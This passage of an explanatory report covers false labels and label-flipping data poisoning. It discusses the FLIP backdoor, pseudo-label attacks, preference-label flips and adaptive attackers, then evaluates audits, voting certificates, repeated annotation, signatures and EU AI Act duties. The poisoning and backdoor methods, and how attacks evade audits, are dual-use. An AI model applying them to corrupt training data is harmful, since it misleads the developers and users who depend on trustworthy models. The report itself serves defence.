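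The other 140 scans get correct labels, 50 because the model flagged them and 90 because someone looked again. If the next model is trained only on the latest year's data and cannot distinguish between the 500 scans, the best-fitting probability of the condition is 140/500, or 0.28, for each scan. That is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the next model misses the condition too.

If the model misses a share m of the condition's cases and a share q of the missed cases is never re-examined, a share mq of the condition's labels is false. With a cut-off of 0.5, the error sustains itself when mq is above 0.5.

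| | Attacked model, q = 80% | Attacked model, q = 40% | Clean model, q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scans | 450 | 450 | 50 |
| False labels in the next training set | 360 | 180 | 40 |
| Best fit for the condition | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Does the next model flag it? | No | Yes | Yes |

The same routine therefore does little harm after a good model but keeps the damage going after a bad one. Under these assumptions, the error could not persist if the hospital re-examined more than half of the missed scans, even if the model missed every case. Real scans vary, and older correct labels would slow or stop the process. The calculation is an illustration, and no experiment cited here measured such a loop in a working hospital.

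The loop mainly preserves errors that nobody sees. A radiologist reads every flagged scan and corrects the false alarms. Users of a spam filter report the spam that reaches them, but they may never notice a wanted email that the filter blocked.

Two cases from Sambasivan and colleagues' interviews come close to this pattern. A practitioner in India trained models on insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims, and estimated that 10–15% of those decisions were wrong. Nobody could go back and correct them. Another team predicted where poachers would strike, and wildlife patrollers disputed the locations. Most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Sending patrols to the predicted places risked leaving others unguarded.

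Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one data problem that caused harm later, and some of these problems took two to three years to surface. The 92% figure covers many problems besides false labels, such as cameras that the weather had moved, and it is based on what the practitioners remembered.

### What stops the error

Human review helps less when the reviewer starts from the model's score. In the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score level, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illness within each level would have given 26.9%, so the doctors could have corrected the model much more than they did.

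An outcome that doesn't depend on the model or its label is more informative. The researchers found the gap in need by comparing scores with diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results. A blood test measures the illness more directly than a bill does, though a diagnosis still depends on a patient seeing a doctor. For the triage model, a later diagnosis could serve as the independent outcome, provided the hospital also follows up patients whose scans nobody flagged.

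Retraining removes the error only if the labels change first. The manufacturer of the cost model repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index of cost and health, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

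In Carlini's experiments, a developer could stop the pseudo-label attack by training once, identifying the added images because the model's predictions for them changed together, and training again without them. This doubled the amount of training, and Carlini expects later attacks to evade the method. Retraining also doesn't repair student models that have already learned from the old model's answers, so the developer needs a record of which models were trained on which outputs.

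## Finding false labels and limiting their effect

Retraining removes an error only after somebody has found the false labels and corrected or deleted them. A developer who can't find them can instead train the model so that no small group of labels has much influence. Both defences need information from outside the training set, for the reasons given earlier, and fail when it is wrong or missing.

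| Defence | What it adds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Label audit | The assumption that most similar examples have correct labels | The false labels agree with one another |
| Limit on influence | An upper limit on the number of labels the attacker changed | The attacker changed more |
| Repeated annotation | Opinions from several people | They share a mistake, or the attacker controls most of them |
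| Verified examples | Answers that an expert has checked | The attack got into the checked examples, or none of them come from the affected group |
| Hashes and signatures | A record of who supplied a label and whether it has changed | The label was false from the start |

### Comparing labels with one another

The simplest audit finds the k examples most similar to a given example and computes the share with a different label. If an email is labeled "wanted" and 16 of the 20 most similar emails are labeled "spam", the share is 0.8. A developer might delete or recheck every example with a share above 0.5. A variant, the prototype audit, averages the features of each class and looks for examples that are closer to another class's average than to their own class's average.

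Confident learning uses a model's predictions instead. A model can memorize the labels it trains on, so each prediction has to come from a model that wasn't trained on that example. The company would split its 1,000 emails into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat this until every email has a prediction. For each class, it would then calculate the average predicted probability of that class among the emails labelled with it. Suppose the average for spam is 0.8. An email labelled "wanted" with a spam probability of 0.93 is above this average, so the method counts it as probable spam. Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to find the suspicious test labels described earlier.

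Both methods fail when the false labels outnumber the correct ones among similar examples. If an attacker has relabelled 30 of the scam's 40 copies "wanted", each false label differs from the labels on 10 of the other 39 copies, or 26%, and each correct label differs from 30 of them, or 77%. With a cut-off of 50%, the neighbour check would delete the ten correct labels and keep the 30 false ones. Confident learning would probably do the same, because its models learn from the same majority.

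### One check on three sets of features

A neighbour check also depends on what counts as similar. Dey and Islam showed how much this matters by auditing the labels of the FLIP attack, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels. They scored the audit by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect audit gives 1. The table shows the neighbour check's scores on the attack that makes a model classify dogs as cats.

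| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| The first network's design, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The images, the labels under audit and the check were the same each time. The last row shows that this type of network can produce excellent features, though it isn't a defence, since a developer with correct labels doesn't need an audit. Training on the poisoned labels ruins the features because it moves the mislabelled dogs among the cats, where their neighbours have the same label.

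Changing the features doesn't help every method. Activation clustering ignores the labels and looks for a separate cluster within each class. Inside the cat class, its AUROC fell from 0.903 on the poisoned network's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's. The poisoned network forms such a cluster because, unlike DINOv2, it has learned the trigger.

DINOv2 adds features learned from ordinary web images. These features suit CIFAR-10 so well that comparing images with their neighbours gives the right class 96.3% of the time. They may work less well for grouping medical scans or satellite pictures, which Dey and Islam did not test.

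### Deleting suspects and retraining

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and trained the network again. They compared a prototype audit on DINOv2 features with SPECTRE, which searches the poisoned network's features for unusual examples. The paper that introduced FLIP recommends SPECTRE as a defence. The training set has 50,000 images, 1,500 of which have false labels.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
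|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog as cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The two methods differ even more in how many correctly labelled images they delete. To catch 90% of the false labels in the truck attack, the prototype audit had to delete 69 correctly labelled images and SPECTRE had to delete 8,555. In the dog attack, the audit had to delete 2,082, while SPECTRE didn't reach 90% even when it deleted half of every class. These figures assume that someone knows when 90% of the false labels have been caught. With a cut-off that a developer could set in practice, the audit caught 91.3% of the false labels in the truck attack but only 67.7% in the dog attack.

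After the audit, the attack also still had success rates of 24.6% for cars as trucks and 24.4% for cats as dogs. Dey and Islam offer a way to anticipate this by counting, for each pair of classes, the images that could take the false label and still agree with at least half of their neighbours. The count was zero for trucks as deer, 265 for dogs as cats, 82 for cats as dogs and 72 for cars as trucks. Above zero, the size of the count made no difference to how well the attack worked after the audit, so only a count of zero seems informative. Of the 90 possible pairs, 29 have a count of zero, and the researchers attacked only one of them.

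A better detection score did not reliably lead to a safer model. In the dog attack, each of these audits deleted the same number of images:

| Audit on DINOv2 features | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Prototype, basic | 0.951 | 23.0% |
| Prototype, trimmed | 0.951 | 25.7% |

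The two audits with the lowest AUROC led to the safest models. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, while deletion affects only the few thousand ranked highest. An audit can rank most of the correct labels well and still put the wrong images first.

The audits' ranking changed again when Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who knew about the prototype audit and flipped only labels that it would score as ordinary. With false alarms held to a fixed limit, the prototype audit found 1.4% of these flips and the neighbour check found 58.5%. When each audit deleted 5% of the data, the neighbour check caught 45.0% of the flips and the prototype audit 28.4%. But after retraining, the attack success rates were 22.2% with the neighbour check and 24.2% with the prototype audit, too close to separate with three runs each. A stronger attacker could also redesign the false labels to evade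 the audit, which this one did not do.

The prototype audit runs DINOv2 over the images and scores them, which takes only about 8% as long as training the network once. SPECTRE needs a network trained on the poisoned labels before it can start, so it doubles the amount of training. All these results come from one dataset, one network design and one trigger.

### Wrong labels that a model has already fitted

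A developer who takes over a trained model may have only the model and its training set. By then the model has usually fitted the wrong labels, so its predictions agree with them. Li and colleagues looked for wrong labels in the gradients instead. An example's gradient shrinks as the model fits the label, but the relative sizes of its components change much less. If a gradient shrinks from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.006, 0.003, 0.001), dividing each number by the total gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) both times.

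In a layer of a deep network, this pattern depends on the activity the input causes and the error signal that comes back from the label. A cat labelled "dog" combines a cat's activity with a dog's error signal, so its pattern matches neither class well. The audit finds the other class that the pattern most resembles, recomputes the gradient with that class as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better than the old one. The method wouldn't work on the one-layer spam filter, whose gradient is (p − y)x, because the label affects only the gradient's size and sign. Removing those leaves only the word counts, which are the same for either label.

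Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. About 40% of the labels in its noisiest set are wrong. They trained two networks until each had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels.

| Sign of a wrong label | Wrong labels flagged, first network | Wrong labels flagged, second network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from the label | 1% | 0% |
| Gradient pattern fits another label better | 72% | 61% |

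At least 97% of the labels the gradient audit flagged were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.94–0.96, compared with 0.73–0.76 for the training loss. Deleting the flagged images and retraining raised the first network's test accuracy from 72.1% to 89.1%. Confident learning raised it to 90.5%, but it required training four more models, which took about 23 minutes. The gradient audit checks 5,000 images in 14 seconds on that network.

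A developer who kept an early copy of the model can find false labels more easily. After two passes through the data, the first network had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and its loss alone identified them with an AUROC of 0.98.

The gradient audit was much weaker on text, with an average AUROC of 0.72. On a version with 100 classes, it also found only 28% of the errors between similar classes, such as two kinds of tree, compared with 54% of those between unrelated classes. Its suggested replacement labels aren't safe to accept automatically, since they were correct for between 39% and 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset.

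Li and colleagues tested the audit on random errors, annotators' mistakes and wrong labels from web searches, but not on labels chosen by an attacker. The audit learns what each class looks like from the labels it is checking. It still worked when 58% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random, presumably because the errors were spread over the nine other classes and the correct label remained the most common. But if the company's employee labels every newsletter "spam", the audit learns that newsletters are spam and has no correctly labeled newsletters to compare them with.

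### Giving each label one vote

Some defences provide a certificate instead of trying to find the false labels. A certificate guarantees that a particular prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed any labels up to a stated number. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

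Suppose the company trains 50 filters, one on each of 50 parts of the data, and 36 classify a message as spam while 14 classify it as wanted. One flipped label can affect only the filter that trained on it, so ten flips can change at most ten votes. Even if the vote narrows to 26 to 24, the message is still classified as spam. An eleventh flip could produce a tie. The guarantee also applies if the company's data has already been altered. If the attacker changed at most ten labels, training on the original ones would have given the same answer.

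For this to work, the part an email goes into must depend only on its text. If it also depended on the label, a flip could move the email to a different part and affect two filters, and the guarantee would cover only five flips.

Splitting the data reduces accuracy, because each filter learns from just 20 emails, about two of them newsletters. Using more parts reduces the influence of each label but makes each model weaker. When an attacker can change only labels, Levine and Feizi reduce this loss of accuracy by training every model on all the images, with labels for its own part only. The table shows how many changes to the training data the predictions for at least half of the test images could provably withstand.

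| Dataset | Label flips | Added or removed examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Over 600 | Over 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | Over 300 | 9 |
| German traffic signs | 176 | 20 |

Accuracy on MNIST was just over 93% in the label-flip test, whereas ordinary networks exceed 99%. The fall from over 300 to nine on CIFAR-10 shows how much the method relies on trustworthy images. Even the larger figure is well below the 1,000 flips FLIP used to reach a 99.4% success rate.

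Khaddaj and colleagues explain that voting struggles on realistic data because many features that a model needs occur in only a few examples, so a model that trains on a small part of the data may never see them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a good prediction requires n examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

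A certificate guarantees that the answer would not change, not that it is correct. If the employee mislabels every newsletter, all 50 filters learn the same mistake and may vote for it unanimously, which would give the wrong answer the strongest guarantee the method allows.

### Certificates from random flips

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, get a similar guarantee by adding noise on purpose. Imagine that the company trains its filter many times, each time flipping every label with probability q, and lets the resulting filters vote. If a share p of them gives the winning answer, an attacker who changes r labels cannot alter it as long as

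r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))].

With p = 0.99 and q = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.9, so the guarantee doesn't cover any flips. With q = 0.4, it is 19.9, so the guarantee covers up to 19 flips. Heavier noise makes the attacker's flips harder to tell from the random ones, but it also makes 99% agreement harder to reach.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the repeated training by using a linear classifier, for which they can calculate a bound on p directly. On a set of dog and fish photographs, the classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. On clean data, the defence lowered accuracy at telling the digits 1 and 7 apart from 99.1% to 94.5%. Levine and Feizi report that the classifier scores below 60% when it has to distinguish all ten digits.

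### Exact answers for small models

Both kinds of certificate are conservative, so a prediction without one may still be safe. Sosnin and colleagues remove this uncertainty by writing the attacker's changes, every training update and the final test as one optimization problem. A solver finds increasingly harmful attacks while proving lower and lower limits on the harm that any attack could do. When the limit equals the harm done by the worst attack found, that value is the exact worst case.

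This method is very slow. The researchers used one-layer models with 80 to 320 training examples and gave the solver an hour for each problem. On an artificial dataset of 100 examples, it finished only for attacks with fewer than six flipped labels. For larger attacks it still produced a valid limit, though perhaps a loose one. Earlier methods for certifying ordinary training were faster, but in these tests the minimum accuracy they could guarantee was 0%.

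### Preference labels that would matter most if false

Yang and colleagues' defence for preference labels uses the same arithmetic that helps the attacker. In the log-linear policies described earlier, flipping a comparison shifts its gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features. The shift is the same size whichever answer the label prefers, so an attacker can't hide an influential comparison by flipping it. The developer ranks the comparisons by the size of the shift and deletes or down-weights the top K, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects.

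Suppose four comparisons have feature differences of lengths 2.0, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and β is 0.1. An attacker who flips two labels could shift the total gradient by up to 0.36. If the developer deletes the two comparisons with the largest differences, the attacker can shift it by at most 0.07, but the developer loses two comparisons that were probably correct and taught the model more than the others.

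Yang and colleagues took 160,000 Reddit-style human preference comparisons and flipped 48,000 of them, far more than anyone would expect in practice. They then measured how much the trained policy differed from one trained on clean labels, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Attack | Defence | Distance from the clean policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the most influential comparisons | None | 0.155 |
| | Deletes the top K | 0.018 |
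| | Gives the top K less weight | 0.064 |
| Flips comparisons to reach a chosen policy | Penalty on moving away from the starting policy | 0.130 |
| | Same penalty, deletes the top K | 0.118 |
| | Same penalty, gives the top K less weight | 0.123 |

The first attack is the best case for deletion. If the attacker flips the top 48,000 comparisons and the developer deletes the same 48,000, no false labels remain, and the distance of 0.018 reflects only the missing data. Against the second attack, deletion reduced the distance by only 9% beyond what the penalty had already achieved.

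The developer also has to choose K without knowing the number of flips. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, but setting it too high discards correct labels. When the attack is small, losing those labels can do more harm than the flips would have. The guarantees apply only to log-linear policies, and so far Yang and colleagues have run only preliminary tests on small policies of other types.

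### Asking several people

Repeated annotation relies on additional labels from other annotators instead of assumptions about the data. Suppose each annotator mislabels 10% of the company's emails, independently of the others, and the majority vote determines each email's label.

| Annotators per email | False labels, all honest | False labels, one always votes for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
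| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.2% |

When three annotators vote, a dishonest one gets a false label accepted whenever either of the others makes a mistake. This is less reliable than using a single honest annotator, but the company doesn't know who is honest. An attacker who controls three of five accounts can get any false label accepted, so the votes must come from separate people.

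Honest annotators also tend to make the same mistakes. In CIFAR-10N, one annotator's labels were wrong 17.2% of the time, and the majority of three was wrong 9.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time or less. Another dataset used by Li and colleagues has about 51 labels for each image. When they picked one at random for each image, 62% of the wrong labels fell on images where fewer than 90% of people had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that an image needs an expert, who can add more than another annotator from the same pool.

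### Checking a small sample properly

An expert who rechecks a random sample will probably notice a large attack. If 3% of the labels are false, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The same chance requires a sample of about 600 if 0.5% are false, and about 1.2 million for the attack by Carlini and colleagues on 0.00025% of LAION-400M. Random checks are practical against careless labelling and crude attacks, but not against attacks that alter only a tiny fraction of the data.

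Verified examples are more useful when a defence can compare the rest of the data with them. According to Han and colleagues, earlier methods used between 100 and 10,000 examples confirmed as clean. The confirmation has to be very reliable, because in tests they cite, five such defences all broke down when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. One of them did worse than guessing after a single image among 100 was poisoned.

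Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, also uses examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. It compares each training image with every confirmed one and averages the verdicts on them, giving more weight to the most similar images. The comparison uses features from a network trained on a different dataset, and SAGE adjusts no weights to fit the confirmed images, so it can work with a couple of dozen. In the tests with altered pictures described earlier, it discarded less than 2% of the training data. But a developer can use it only after finding at least one real case, and a confirmed case from one attack may be little help in detecting a different attack on the same data.

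### Signed and hashed label files

A hash can show that a label file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the labels were true. A digital signature adds a secret key, so anyone can check which key holder approved the file.

If annotators sign each label when they enter it, the company can also detect changes that colleagues make before the file is finished. But a dishonest annotator's own false labels will pass every check.

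Signatures still help after someone discovers the dishonest annotator. The company can find every label that person signed, delete or recheck them all, and identify the models trained on them. Without that record, it would have to look for false labels one by one.

### Legal duties and official advice

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these defences legal duties for high-risk systems, such as models that score people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become inputs for later operation, as in the hospital whose missed scans became new labels. Article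 10 also covers ordinary errors, requiring developers to manage the origin and labelling of their data and to make the data as free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose.

Neither article prescribes a method or a maximum share of false labels. A developer could presumably comply by using audits, repeated annotation, access controls or a combination of these, if they suit the risk.

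These duties do not apply yet. A document from the Council of the European Union gives the original starting dates for most high-risk rules as 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose changes the law firm Osborne Clarke marks up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the Council adopted the law on 29 June 2026 and that it entered into force on 27 July. The new dates appear in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator:

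| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The later date would probably apply to the hospital's triage model if it counts as a medical device. An ordinary spam filter is unlikely to be high-risk.

The US-led guidance, *AI Data Security*, creates no legal duties. According to ExecutiveGov, it is meant for federal agencies, owners of critical infrastructure and private companies, and its recommendations against poisoned data include verifying where data came from when collecting them and running quality controls. The guidance also recommends digital signatures for approved changes to a dataset, alongside the hashes mentioned earlier. If an annotator with permission to enter labels enters false ones, the developer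 would have to depend on the quality controls to catch them.
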